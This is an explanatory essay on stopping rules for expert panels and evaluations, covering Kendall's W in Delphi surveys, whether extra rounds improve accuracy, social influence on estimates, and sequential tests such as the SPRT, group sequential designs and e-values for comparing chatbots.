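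Part of the small panel's problem is that the chi-square test is only an approximation. In simulations, Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, found that the test is too cautious with fewer than 20 judges, so it often misses real agreement. Legendre recommends a permutation test, in which researchers shuffle each judge's ranks many times and count how often the shuffled ranks give a W at least as high as the real one. With three judges and four items, researchers can count every case. If the first judge's order is fixed, the other two can rank the items in 24 × 24 = 576 ways, and 31 of these give a W of at least 0.78. The exact p-value is 31/576, or 0.054, which is still not significant.

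A better test doesn't fix the stopping rule. As Legendre explains, a significant W shows only that at least one judge agrees with one or some of the others, not that all of them agree. The W needed for significance also falls as the panel grows. With ten items, the chi-square test requires a W of about 0.38 with five judges but only 0.04 with fifty, so organisers could meet the rule by adding judges.

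Researchers have nevertheless used significance to decide when to stop. In *A Delphi method on the positive impact of COVID-19 on higher education*, Tee, Rasli and colleagues (2022) asked academics in Malaysia how the pandemic had benefited universities. They sorted the suggestions into seven groups, which 29 experts then ranked by importance. W was 0.39 with a p-value below 0.001. The researchers concluded that the rankings were consistent and another round was unnecessary. But with 29 judges and seven items, any W above about 0.07 would have been significant. The average correlation between two experts was only 0.37. The experts had also ranked the groups just once, so none of them had been able to reconsider after seeing the overall ranking.

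Tee and colleagues wrote that a low W always has a high p-value, but the panel of fifty is a counterexample. They also took a significant W to mean that the experts were applying essentially the same standard. That interpretation comes from a widely used statistics textbook by Siegel and Castellan, which Legendre quotes as applying it to any "high or significant" W. It is reasonable when W is high, but not when W is merely significant.

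### Schmidt's rule for ranking surveys

Schmidt (1997) set out a procedure for ranking surveys because earlier surveys of this kind in information systems research had lacked a definitive method and statistical support for their conclusions. The experts suggest items, shorten the list, then rank what remains. After each ranking round, the organisers calculate W and each item's average rank, report the results to the panel and ask for new rankings. They stop when W shows strong agreement or has levelled off between rounds.

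On Schmidt's scale, a W of 0.1 means very weak agreement, 0.3 weak, 0.5 moderate, 0.7 strong and 0.9 unusually strong. Many organisers aim for 0.7. For example, the plan in *Achieving consensus on priority items for paediatric palliative care outcome measurement* was to stop holding rounds once W exceeded 0.7.

The labels are conventions and don't adjust for panel size. Two people who rank items at random will reach "moderate" agreement on average. A W of 0.7 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.55 among three judges and 0.69 among thirty. Organisers of small panels would do better to set a target for the average correlation rather than for W.

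Schmidt's two conditions can also be met at different times. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts ranked eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. W rose from 0.74 in the first round to 0.85 in the second and 0.93 in the third. A target of 0.7 would have ended the study after one round, although the experts went on to agree much more closely. Waiting for W to level off might have taken more than three rounds.

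W can also level off at a low value. In *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions*, experts judged possible indicators of how well clinics could handle an emergency. Over two rounds, W rose from 0.161 to 0.169 for the indicators' importance and from 0.197 to 0.199 for their feasibility. The organisers had good reason to stop, since another round would probably have changed little. But they called the agreement "satisfactory", although Schmidt's scale puts it between very weak and weak. *Developing a readiness evaluation framework for public hospital-led digital home nursing services* reports similar values, which were also statistically significant, and more accurately describes them as limited agreement.

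W can stay constant even when the ranking changes. For example, if all the experts reverse their rankings between rounds, W stays the same. Organisers who use the levelling-off condition should therefore also check that the items' average ranks have settled, as they would check for stability in a survey that uses ratings.

A target is also of little use if organisers lower it when the panel falls short. *International consensus on sports, exercise, and physical activity participation during post-operative interventions* (Tucker, Heneghan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed surgeons and physiotherapists about recovery from spinal surgery in adolescents. The researchers aimed for a W of 0.7 and got 0.47 in the third round. They accepted moderate agreement and a significant p-value instead, and did not hold a fourth round. One of their reasons was sound, which was that people with minority views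 might drop out. But a cap of three rounds would have justified stopping without lowering the target.

### Disputed items, opposed camps and shared mistakes

W is a single number for the whole list, so it does not identify the items in dispute. In the Malaysian study, education reform and the use of technology had average ranks of 2.0 and 2.4, well ahead of the rest. Three other groups had averages between 4.2 and 4.5, close to the middle of a seven-place list. As with ratings, an average near the middle can mean that some experts ranked an item high and others ranked it low. Organisers can show whether this happened by publishing the spread of ranks for each item, or the share of experts who placed it in the top half of the list. In the computer code study, W was 0.93, but a check of all 28 pairs of items showed that the experts still disagreed about the order of some.

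W can also hide opposed camps. Suppose 15 of 20 judges rank the items in one order and the other five in the reverse order. W is then ((15 − 5)/20)² = 0.25. A panel of 20 with no camps, in which any two judges' rankings have a correlation of 0.21, gives the same value. More discussion might bring the second panel closer together, but the first may need to publish two rankings.

Legendre found two groups of judges in data on mites from 70 soil samples. The judges were 35 mite species, and the samples were ranked by each species' abundance in them. W across all 35 species was only 0.07 but highly significant (p = 0.0001). Within the two groups, W was 0.31 and 0.29. An index combining all 35 species mixed the two groups' different patterns, and environmental conditions explained 13% of its variation. For an index of the 20 species that agreed best within the larger group, they explained 73%.

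Organisers who suspect that groups disagree with each other can calculate W separately for each one, as Tucker and colleagues did. They report 0.47 for the surgeons, 0.19 for the physiotherapists and 0.47 for everyone together. These figures can't all describe the same people and statements. Pooling two groups does not remove the disagreement within either, so the overall W cannot exceed the average of the two groups' values, weighted by group size. Here that average is about 0.34.

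Even a W of 1 does not show that the ranking is right, because the formula compares the judges only with each other. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on the legal tasks of a magistrate, four AI judges ranked the models with a W of 0.984. The researchers took this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. They may be right, and a fifth judge of the same kind would probably have changed the ranking very little. But the judges would also have agreed if they all favoured the same irrelevant feature, such as length. Two of the four were Gemini models from Google, which makes a shared preference more likely. Errors that all the judges share can be found only by comparing their rankings with something else, such as known answers or the verdicts of human experts.

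*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared AI models' scores for student essays with human grades. The models' agreement with each other on the overall score was statistically significant, although W was only 0.32. Their agreement with human graders was close to zero. The human grades may also have been wrong, and some of the study's W values are puzzling. The lowest value for three runs of the same model was 0.00, which normally implies an average correlation of −0.5, as if the runs tended to rank the essays in opposite orders. The near-zero agreement with human graders is more informative and does not depend on W.

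### W and other measures of agreement

W uses only the order of the items, so it ignores differences in how generous the judges are. Suppose one teacher gives three essays 50, 60 and 70 points and another gives them 70, 80 and 90. W is 1, because both teachers rank the essays identically. This agreement is enough to award a prize for the best essay, but if the pass mark is 65, the teachers disagree about whether the first two essays pass.

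The intraclass correlation uses the scores themselves and estimates how much of their variation comes from differences between the essays. The version that measures absolute agreement counts a difference in generosity as disagreement, and it is 0.33 for these two teachers. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it is exactly 0 for the teachers' scores. Alpha can also handle categories and missing judgments, whereas the standard formula for W requires every judge to rank every item.

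W can also be misleadingly low when organisers calculate it from ratings. In *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts*, experts gave nearly all the items top ratings. Every item met the threshold for consensus in the first round, and the survey ended there under a rule set in advance. W was still low because the ratings varied too little for the experts to agree on an order. A stopping rule based on W would have prolonged the survey even though the experts already agreed.

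Some evaluations of AI judges use several coefficients for different purposes. *MIRAGE* (2025), a test of AI models on questions about agriculture, used W to compare three AI judges with each other and the intraclass correlation to compare repeated runs of the same judge. The three judges' W values ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, equivalent to average correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. *DV-World* (2026), which tests AI agents that create charts, compares human and AI judges using Krippendorff's alpha or weighted kappa for individual scoring decisions, the intraclass correlation for the total score on each task, and Kendall's tau, a measure for two rankings, for the final order of the agents. An AI judge could agree with humans on the final order but not on individual scoring decisions if its mistakes on individual tasks averaged out. Developers who only want to know which agent is best could then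 stop collecting judgments earlier than those who need a reliable score for every chart.

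## Do further rounds make an expert panel more accurate?

Agreement, stability and Kendall's W all compare a panel's answers with one another. To test whether extra rounds bring a panel closer to the truth, researchers must ask questions whose answers they already know or can look up later. In most such experiments, a second round made the group's answer slightly more accurate. Later rounds improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it, even though the participants' answers kept converging.

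### Accuracy by round

Dalkey's *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (1969) describes the first large set of tests, which RAND ran in 1968. Students in groups of 11 to 30 answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, they saw their group's median and the range of the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Each of the eleven groups improved on at least as many questions as it got worse on.

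Reconsidering answers alone does not explain the gain. One group reconsidered 20 questions after a day without feedback, and its median improved on nine and worsened on nine. The median of a comparison group that received feedback improved on eight and worsened on five. In a third round, that group's median improved on five questions and worsened on four, so most of its improvement came in the second round. With 20 questions, these small differences could be due to chance. But in another of Dalkey's experiments, which had four rounds, the answers were also most accurate in the second.

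Brockhoff's *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* reports a longer test with 32 bank employees in Kiel, Germany, in 1973. They worked in four groups at computer terminals, where they answered factual questions about finance and made forecasts, mostly about the following six months. Each question had five rounds. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the correct answer.

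| Questions | Group size | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| Factual | 7 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Factual | 9 | 22 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 16 |
| Factual | 11 | 24 | 29 | 23 | 28 | 22 |
| Forecasts | 5 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Forecasts | 7 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 36 | 36 |
| Forecasts | 9 | 25 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Forecasts | 11 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

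On the factual questions, three of the four groups were most accurate in the third round and then got worse. The group of five finished with a larger error than it started with. Yet in every group, the answers to at least 80% of the questions were closer together in the fifth round than in the first. Organisers who waited for the spread of answers to shrink would have kept these groups going while their accuracy fell. Brockhoff concluded that organisers should not go beyond three rounds, although the differences between rounds were not statistically significant.

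Erffmeyer, Erffmeyer and Lane (1986) found the limit one round later. In their experiment, the quality of the answers rose until the fourth round but not after.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) provides the broadest comparison. It reviews studies that compared Delphi panels with "statistical groups", whose members answer separately without seeing each other's answers. The Delphi panels did better in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. This is good evidence that controlled feedback helps, but it does not establish how many rounds are best, and counting studies this way gives tiny improvements as much weight as large ones. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that few studies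 have checked Delphi's accuracy and that many of those don't describe the relevant conditions.

### Why a second round can help

In the RAND experiments, the students who kept their first answer tended to have been more accurate than those who changed it. This is enough to improve the group's average. Suppose the right answer is 100, three panellists say 110 and three say 170, so the average is 140. If the first three keep their answer and the others move to 140, the average falls to 125. The average can improve this way without anyone learning more about the subject, but the result depends on who moves. If the three who said 170 keep their answer and the others move to 140, the average rises to 155.

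Dalkey found that this explained only part of the improvement. Among students whose answers were equally far from the median, those who were further from the truth changed more, as if they had some knowledge they hadn't used the first time. But the pull of the median was much stronger.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, propose identifying people who resist influence and using their answers to improve the group's estimate. This method could mislead organisers, because people can resist influence through overconfidence as well as knowledge. Many of the RAND students who stuck to their answers were also already close to the median, so they had little reason to change them.

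Another round can also spread new arguments, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Dalkey asked students with unusual answers to give their reasons and showed a summary to the whole group. The group's accuracy improved no more than that of a control group that saw only the statistics. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback of either statistics or arguments worked better than none. The students in Dalkey's RAND experiment had only their own opinions to exchange, and he thought that hard information might have a different effect. An organiser who can show the panel a new clinical trial therefore has a better reason to hold another round than one who can only recirculate the same opinions.

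### Why agreement grows faster than accuracy

A simple identity connects the error of a group's average with the errors of its members:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers.

Every forecaster on a panel can become more accurate without the panel's average improving. Suppose two forecasters predict 80 and 140, and the true value is 100. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. That equals the average of their individual squared errors (1,000) minus the variance of their answers (900). If they then move to 105 and 115, their individual squared errors average only 125, but the variance falls to 25, so the squared error of the panel's average is still 100.

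This makes the spread of answers a less reliable guide to accuracy in later rounds. In the first round at RAND, the group's average error rose in proportion to the standard deviation of the answers, so close agreement was a fairly good sign. In the second round, the same standard deviation went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much for the small gain in accuracy. A panel that reaches a given spread after feedback is therefore likely to be less accurate than one that had the same spread in the first round.

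Five years later, another RAND researcher criticized the method much more harshly. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and described the method's results as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He argued that Delphi estimates would remain suspect until researchers checked them against independent evidence, and that governments and companies should stop using the method until then. The experiments support his distrust of convergence, but he admitted that he had not proved his wider claim that most Delphi results are probably unreliable. Rowe and Wright's later count suggests that the method usually beats a simple average, though its results could still be unreliable.

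Participants can also become tired or bored. Towards the end of Brockhoff's sessions, some of the bank employees used the comment facility to express impatience instead of exchanging information. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) note in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that group members can also follow the most dogmatic person, concentrate on information that everyone already has, or leave the work to others. In their forecasting experiment, group size affected how often people changed their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved accuracy.

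Dropout alone can increase agreement while making a panel less accurate. Suppose six experts estimate 80 and four estimate 130, so that their average equals the true value of 100. If two of the four high estimators drop out, the standard deviation shrinks from 24 to 22, which means closer agreement, but the average falls to 92.5. Laboratory experiments are a poor test of this danger because they are short. Brockhoff's computer sessions took about four hours, whereas a postal or online Delphi study can take months.

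### Two experiments on social influence

The title of Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues' 2011 paper, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, suggests that people should not see each other's estimates. But Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that seeing others' estimates made groups more accurate. Both teams asked people to estimate a quantity several times and paid them for accuracy.

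| | Lorenz and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 12 | 40 |
| Questions | Swiss geography, immigration and crime | Mostly quantities in pictures, such as sweets in a jar |
| Estimates per question | 5 | 3 |
| Feedback | Average of the whole group, or all its estimates | Average of four other participants |
| Measure of the group's answer | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
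| Spread of answers | Fell sharply | Fell by 43% |
| Error of the group's answer | No significant change | Fell by 11% |

The two experiments had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In both, the spread fell much more than the error. The error fell slightly in Lorenz and colleagues' groups, especially when participants saw only the average, but most of the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Becker and colleagues had larger groups, which makes a small improvement easier to detect, and the average error fell in 12 of their 13 groups.

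The choice of average also affects accuracy. The students in Zurich often guessed the wrong order of magnitude, so a few enormous guesses dominated the ordinary mean. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean of the first guesses was 2,644. The geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* guesses together and takes the *n*th root, was 132. Using the geometric mean reduced the error from 1,337% to 28% without a second round.

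Some of the improvement in Zurich may have been luck. Participants saw the ordinary mean, which was much higher than most guesses and pulled those guesses upwards. Because most guesses happened to be too low, this moved them towards the truth. Becker and colleagues describe a similar effect. For 21 of their 24 estimates of calories, prices and numbers of objects, moving from the median towards the mean meant moving towards the truth. Organisers who show their panel the median, as Dalkey did, can't count on this benefit.

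The form of the feedback is a less likely explanation. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found similar gains whether people saw all the estimates or only their average (*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*). It does matter whose estimates people see. Becker and colleagues also tested groups in which everyone was connected only to one central participant. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, this arrangement made the groups less accurate. An organiser who gives prominence to one famous expert's views runs a similar risk.

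Lorenz and colleagues also found that participants who saw other people's estimates became more confident, although the group's answer was not significantly more accurate. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and sometimes outside it. A rule that stops a study when panellists feel sure could therefore end it because they have seen each other agree.

### Predicting whether another round will help

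*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model in which social influence can help or harm a group, depending on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. The organisers of a real panel can measure its diversity but usually not its accuracy.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, looked for a way to predict whether interaction will make a group more accurate without knowing the right answer. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two above. Groups were more likely to improve after interaction when their first estimates had a long tail of very high values. A few absurd guesses distort the average in such groups, and it can help if some members have more influence than others, since an influential member is unlikely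 to be one of the few who made those guesses. When the first estimates were closer to a bell curve, unequal influence made the group less accurate. The finding applies to numerical estimates. An organiser who sees a long tail could also simply use the median.

Dalkey suggested skipping the second round for questions on which the first answer was probably already accurate, because changes to a very accurate answer usually make it worse. He identified these questions by combining the spread of the first answers with the students' ratings, from 1 to 5, of their own knowledge or confidence. When the spread was small and the average rating was at least 3, the median was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15. With an equally small spread but an average rating between 2 and 2.5, it was wrong by a factor of about 2.2. The ratings were useful only as a group average, and did not identify the more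 accurate individuals either at RAND or in Brockhoff's groups.

### Rational experts can agree without sharing what they know

A panel might agree on a poor answer even without conformity or fatigue. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) covers two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs and then receive different private information. They take turns stating their probability of some event, and each learns what they can from the other's number. If there are finitely many possible situations, they always end up with the same probability, but it may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their information directly.

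Suppose a machine has two dials, each equally likely to show any digit from 0 to 9, and it jams if the digits match. Two inspectors each see a different dial. Whatever digits they see, both estimate a 10% chance of a jam, and they can exchange these estimates for any number of rounds without learning anything. If both dials show 7, the machine is certain to jam, and the inspectors could find this out by telling each other their digits.

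The example depends on every digit being equally likely. If each digit had a slightly different probability, an inspector's exact answer would reveal the digit, and both would know the truth by the second round. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that exchanging exact probabilities almost always works as well as sharing the underlying information. But real experts tend to give round numbers. If the digits' probabilities ranged from 8% to 12% and the inspectors rounded to the nearest 10%, both would again answer 10% in every round.

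Even when exchanging probabilities does work, opinions can stay the same for a while before they change. Suppose somebody draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 9, and Ann and Ben estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's groups are divided. The ticket is number 1. In each round, they write down their probabilities at the same time and then compare them.

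| Round | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Ben learns from Ann's first answer that the number is between 1 and 6, and Ann learns from Ben's that it is between 1 and 4. Both knew this already, so they repeat their answers. But if Ann's group had been 4–6, she would have learned from Ben's first answer that the ticket was number 4, and she would have raised her probability to 100%. Since she repeated her answer instead, Ben now knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and he lowers his probability to 1/3.

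A stability rule would have stopped the process after the second round, just before Ben changed his mind. With more tickets and suitable groups, the answers can stay the same for any number of rounds before they change. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking panellists for their evidence as well as their estimates. If Ann had told Ben at the start that the number was between 1 and 3, they would have agreed immediately.

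## How can results be checked after every judgment without raising the error rate?

The organiser of a Delphi study sees new results only at the end of a round. A company that asks people which of two chatbots gave the better answer can check the results after every judgment, and it saves money if it stops as soon as one chatbot is clearly ahead. But standard statistical tests assume a single check of the data, so a company that checks more often has to correct for the extra checks to keep its error rate from rising.

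### Why peeking misleads

Peeking means testing the data repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result, without correcting for the repetition. If two chatbots are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Testing after every judgment gives a new chance of a false positive each time, so the study can stop on a lucky streak that would have faded if it had continued.

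Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969). Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their figures for researchers who test at the 5% level after every observation:

| Number of tests | False positives, normally distributed measurements | False positives, either-or preferences |
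|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The rate for measurements is lower because each test reuses the data from the one before. The rate for preferences starts even lower because a two-sided test can't reach the 5% level until the sixth judgment, even if every judge prefers the same chatbot. The rates in both columns keep rising with more tests, and a researcher who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a false positive.

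Repeated checks also raise the error rate on AI leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked one model above another in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single check at a time chosen in advance, the same methods erred in less than 4% of runs.

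The simplest remedy is a stricter significance threshold for each test. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* describes McPherson's calculation that ten tests at the 1.07% level have a combined false positive rate of 5%. This works only if the researchers fix the number of tests in advance.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), a way to test after every observation. According to Ludbrook, it was a military secret during the Second World War because it was a cheap and sensitive way to test munitions. Wald (1945) made it public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

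The test compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose the company wants to know whether its new chatbot wins 50% of comparisons with the old one or 70%. A win has a probability of 0.7 under the second hypothesis and 0.5 under the first, so it is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely if the new chatbot is better. A loss is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over all the judgments gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the 70% hypothesis predicts the results so far. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the log-likelihood ratio after *w* wins and *l* losses is

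Λ = *w* ln 1.4 + *l* ln 0.6 ≈ 0.34*w* − 0.51*l*.

The company sets an upper limit *B* and a lower limit *A*. It concludes that the win rate is 70% if Λ reaches *B*, concludes that it is 50% if Λ falls to *A*, and otherwise collects another judgment.

The limits depend on two error rates. Let α be the chance of concluding 70% when the truth is 50%, and β the chance of concluding 50% when the truth is 70%. Lauritzen (2004), in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, gives a short derivation. Take any sequence of wins and losses that ends at the upper limit. Its log-likelihood ratio is at least *B*, so the sequence is at least *e*^*B* times as probable under the 70% hypothesis as under the 50% hypothesis. This is true of every sequence that ends there, so it is also true of their total probability. Under the 70% hypothesis that total is 1 − β, and under the 50% hypothesis it is α. Therefore

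1 − β ≥ *e*^*B* α, or α ≤ (1 − β) / *e*^*B*.

The same argument at the lower limit gives β ≤ (1 − α)*e*^*A*. Wald's limits treat these inequalities as equalities:

*B* = ln((1 − β)/α) and *A* = ln(β/(1 − α)).

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and −2.94. The derivation adds up the probabilities of sequences of every length, so it already accounts for checking after every judgment.

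Λ moves in steps and usually ends slightly beyond a limit, so the inequalities are not exact equalities, but the effect on the error rates is small. With limits of ±2.94, neither error rate can exceed 1/19, or 5.3%, and the two together cannot exceed 10%. The two rates can also differ. For example, *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the SPRT to decide how many answers to draw from one model, and allows a very high β to save samples.

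The chatbot test ends after nine straight wins (9 × 0.336 = 3.03) or six straight losses (6 × 0.511 = 3.07). Fewer losses are needed because each loss is stronger evidence against the 70% hypothesis than each win is for it.

Most tests take longer than this. If the true win rate is 70%, Λ rises by an average of 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 per judgment. About 95% of tests end near 2.94 and 5% near −2.94, so Λ ends at about 2.65 on average, and the test takes an average of 2.65/0.082 ≈ 32 judgments. If the true win rate is 50%, the same calculation gives about 30. The overshoot adds a few judgments to both figures. A test with a fixed number of judgments and the same error rates needs about 62.

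Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer judgments on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A single test can still run well past 62 judgments, and a company that adds a cap has to recalculate the error rates.

The same data can lead to different conclusions depending on the stopping limits. Ludbrook used a version of the test with a built-in cap to compare two ways of keeping cut roses fresh. In each pair, one rose was kept in a chemical solution and the other in rainwater, and the rose whose first petal fell later won. The solution won ten of the first eleven comparisons, enough to end the trial in its favour at the 5% level. At the 1% level, the trial would have continued to the 23rd pair and ended without a significant difference, although the solution had won 18 times. The chatbot company's test would have stopped after 14 pairs and chosen the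 solution.

### A few planned looks

Checking after every observation is often impractical. The committee that monitors a clinical trial may meet only a few times a year, and an AI company may run its tests in batches. Group sequential designs allow a small number of planned checks and require stronger evidence at each one than a single test would, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, compare the two best-known designs. Both use a standardised test statistic, which has to exceed 1.96 for significance at the 5% level in a study with a single look. Pocock's design uses a higher threshold that stays the same at every look. With five looks, it is 2.41. The O'Brien–Fleming design starts with a high threshold and lowers it at each look. With five looks, the threshold at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which falls from 4.56 to 2.04.

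If a company plans 100 judgments and looks after every 20, a chatbot needs roughly this many wins to end the test in its favour:

| Judgments so far | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15 | 27 | 38 | 49 | 60 |
| Pocock | 16 | 28 | 40 | 51 | 63 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Cannot stop | 31 | 41 | 51 | 61 |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming design, even 20 wins out of 20 are not enough to stop at the first look. Pocock's design makes early stopping easier, but a chatbot with 61 or 62 wins at the end falls below its final threshold.

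Researchers also have to plan for more observations with some designs than with others. Keeping a 90% chance of detecting the same difference takes about 21% more observations with five looks than with a single look under Pocock's design, and 3% more under O'Brien–Fleming. According to *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025), the increase under Pocock's design grows sharply between two and four looks and more slowly after that.

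In return, many studies end early. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) applied group sequential designs to animal experiments that would otherwise have used an average of 22.5 animals each. Stopping early only for positive results saved slightly more than one animal per experiment. Pocock's design saved nearly five when it also allowed stopping experiments that were unlikely to reach significance, known as stopping for futility. The share of experiments with a significant result fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

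#### Error spending

The original designs assume a fixed number of looks at equal intervals, but real studies often can't keep to that schedule. DeMets and Lan describe the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. The monitoring committee planned seven looks under the O'Brien–Fleming design. At the sixth look, the test statistic for deaths was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23. The committee had a long discussion, partly because stopping would leave open whether the drug still helped after five years, and then stopped the trial almost a year early.

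Critics later pointed out that the committee had met according to the calendar and not after equal numbers of deaths. They also asked what would have happened if it had called an extra meeting. Lan and DeMets responded with error spending, which treats the 5% error rate as a budget. Before the study, the researchers choose a function that determines how much of the budget they may have used by the time they have collected a fraction *t* of the planned data. A function that imitates Pocock's design is

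0.05 × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*).

Halfway through the study, this function has released 3.1 of the 5 percentage points of false-positive risk, while one that imitates O'Brien–Fleming has released only about 0.6. At each look, the researchers set the threshold so that the added chance of a false positive equals the amount released since the previous look. They can therefore add or move looks without changing the total risk.

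Someone could abuse this freedom by looking more often whenever the results approach the threshold. DeMets and Lan report that with the common functions, the error rate changes very little even if someone responds to a strong trend by more than doubling the frequency of looks. With less suitable functions, the most extreme abuse could double the error rate.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used Pocock's approach to compare AI models that answer questions about images. They tested 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50 on a public leaderboard. When two models' scores differed by more than 2 points, the method usually left at least 60% of the questions unused. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all the questions. But the researchers could end these close comparisons early by declaring the models equivalent once the difference was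 clearly below 2 points.

The sequential method distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. Part of this advantage comes from the sequential method being allowed to use more questions, up to 14,400. The researchers did not correct for testing many pairs, so the 5% error rate applies to each comparison, not to the whole ranking.

### Stopping at any time

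A statistical guarantee is anytime-valid if it holds no matter when data collection stops. Anytime-valid methods don't require deciding in advance how many judgments to collect or when to check the results. Many of these methods are based on the bets of an imaginary gambler.

The gambler starts with $1 and, before each judgment, bets 40% of her money on the new chatbot at even odds. A win multiplies her money by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6, the same ratios as in the SPRT. If the chatbots are equally good, the two multipliers average 1, so she cannot expect to gain. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the new chatbot is better. Statisticians call a measure of evidence an e-value if it is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The gambler's running total is an e-process, meaning it is an e-value at every possible stopping time.

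Ville's inequality limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game to 1 in 20. Suppose many gamblers play and each quits on reaching $20. Because the game is fair, their average wealth stays at $1, so at most 5% of them can reach $20. If more did, the average would be above $1. The company can therefore check the results after every judgment, declare the new chatbot better once the gambler has $20, and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%.

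Unlike the SPRT, this method lets the company stop for any reason, such as running out of money, and resume an inconclusive study later. The guarantee also covers every win rate of 50% or less, even if the 70% hypothesis is wrong.

A poor guess about the win rate costs time instead. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that the expected number of judgments is approximately ln(1/α) divided by the average growth of the logarithm of the gambler's money. For α = 5% and a gambler who happens to choose the best stake, this gives:

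| True win rate | Best stake | Expected judgments | Fixed-size test with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 36 | 62 |
| 60% | 20% | 149 | 265 |
| 55% | 10% | 598 | 1,077 |

Halving the chatbot's advantage roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. A gambler who stakes 40% of her money each time when the true win rate is 60% will tend to lose money, even though she is betting on the better chatbot. Khosravi and Huo guard against this by averaging the wealth of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. The average will reach $20 by the time the most successful gambler has $100, so not knowing the right stake delays the result but doesn't make it invalid. If the chatbots are equally good, the average will probably never reach $20, so the company needs a cap on the number of judgments.

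#### Ranges that stay valid

The same idea produces a range of plausible values. Suppose a separate gambler bets against each possible win rate, and a win rate is ruled out once the gambler betting against it has $20. The win rates that remain form a 95% confidence sequence. This range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true win rate throughout data collection, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval is guaranteed only for a single check planned in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), by Steven Howard, Aaditya Ramdas and co-authors, gives general ways to construct these sequences.

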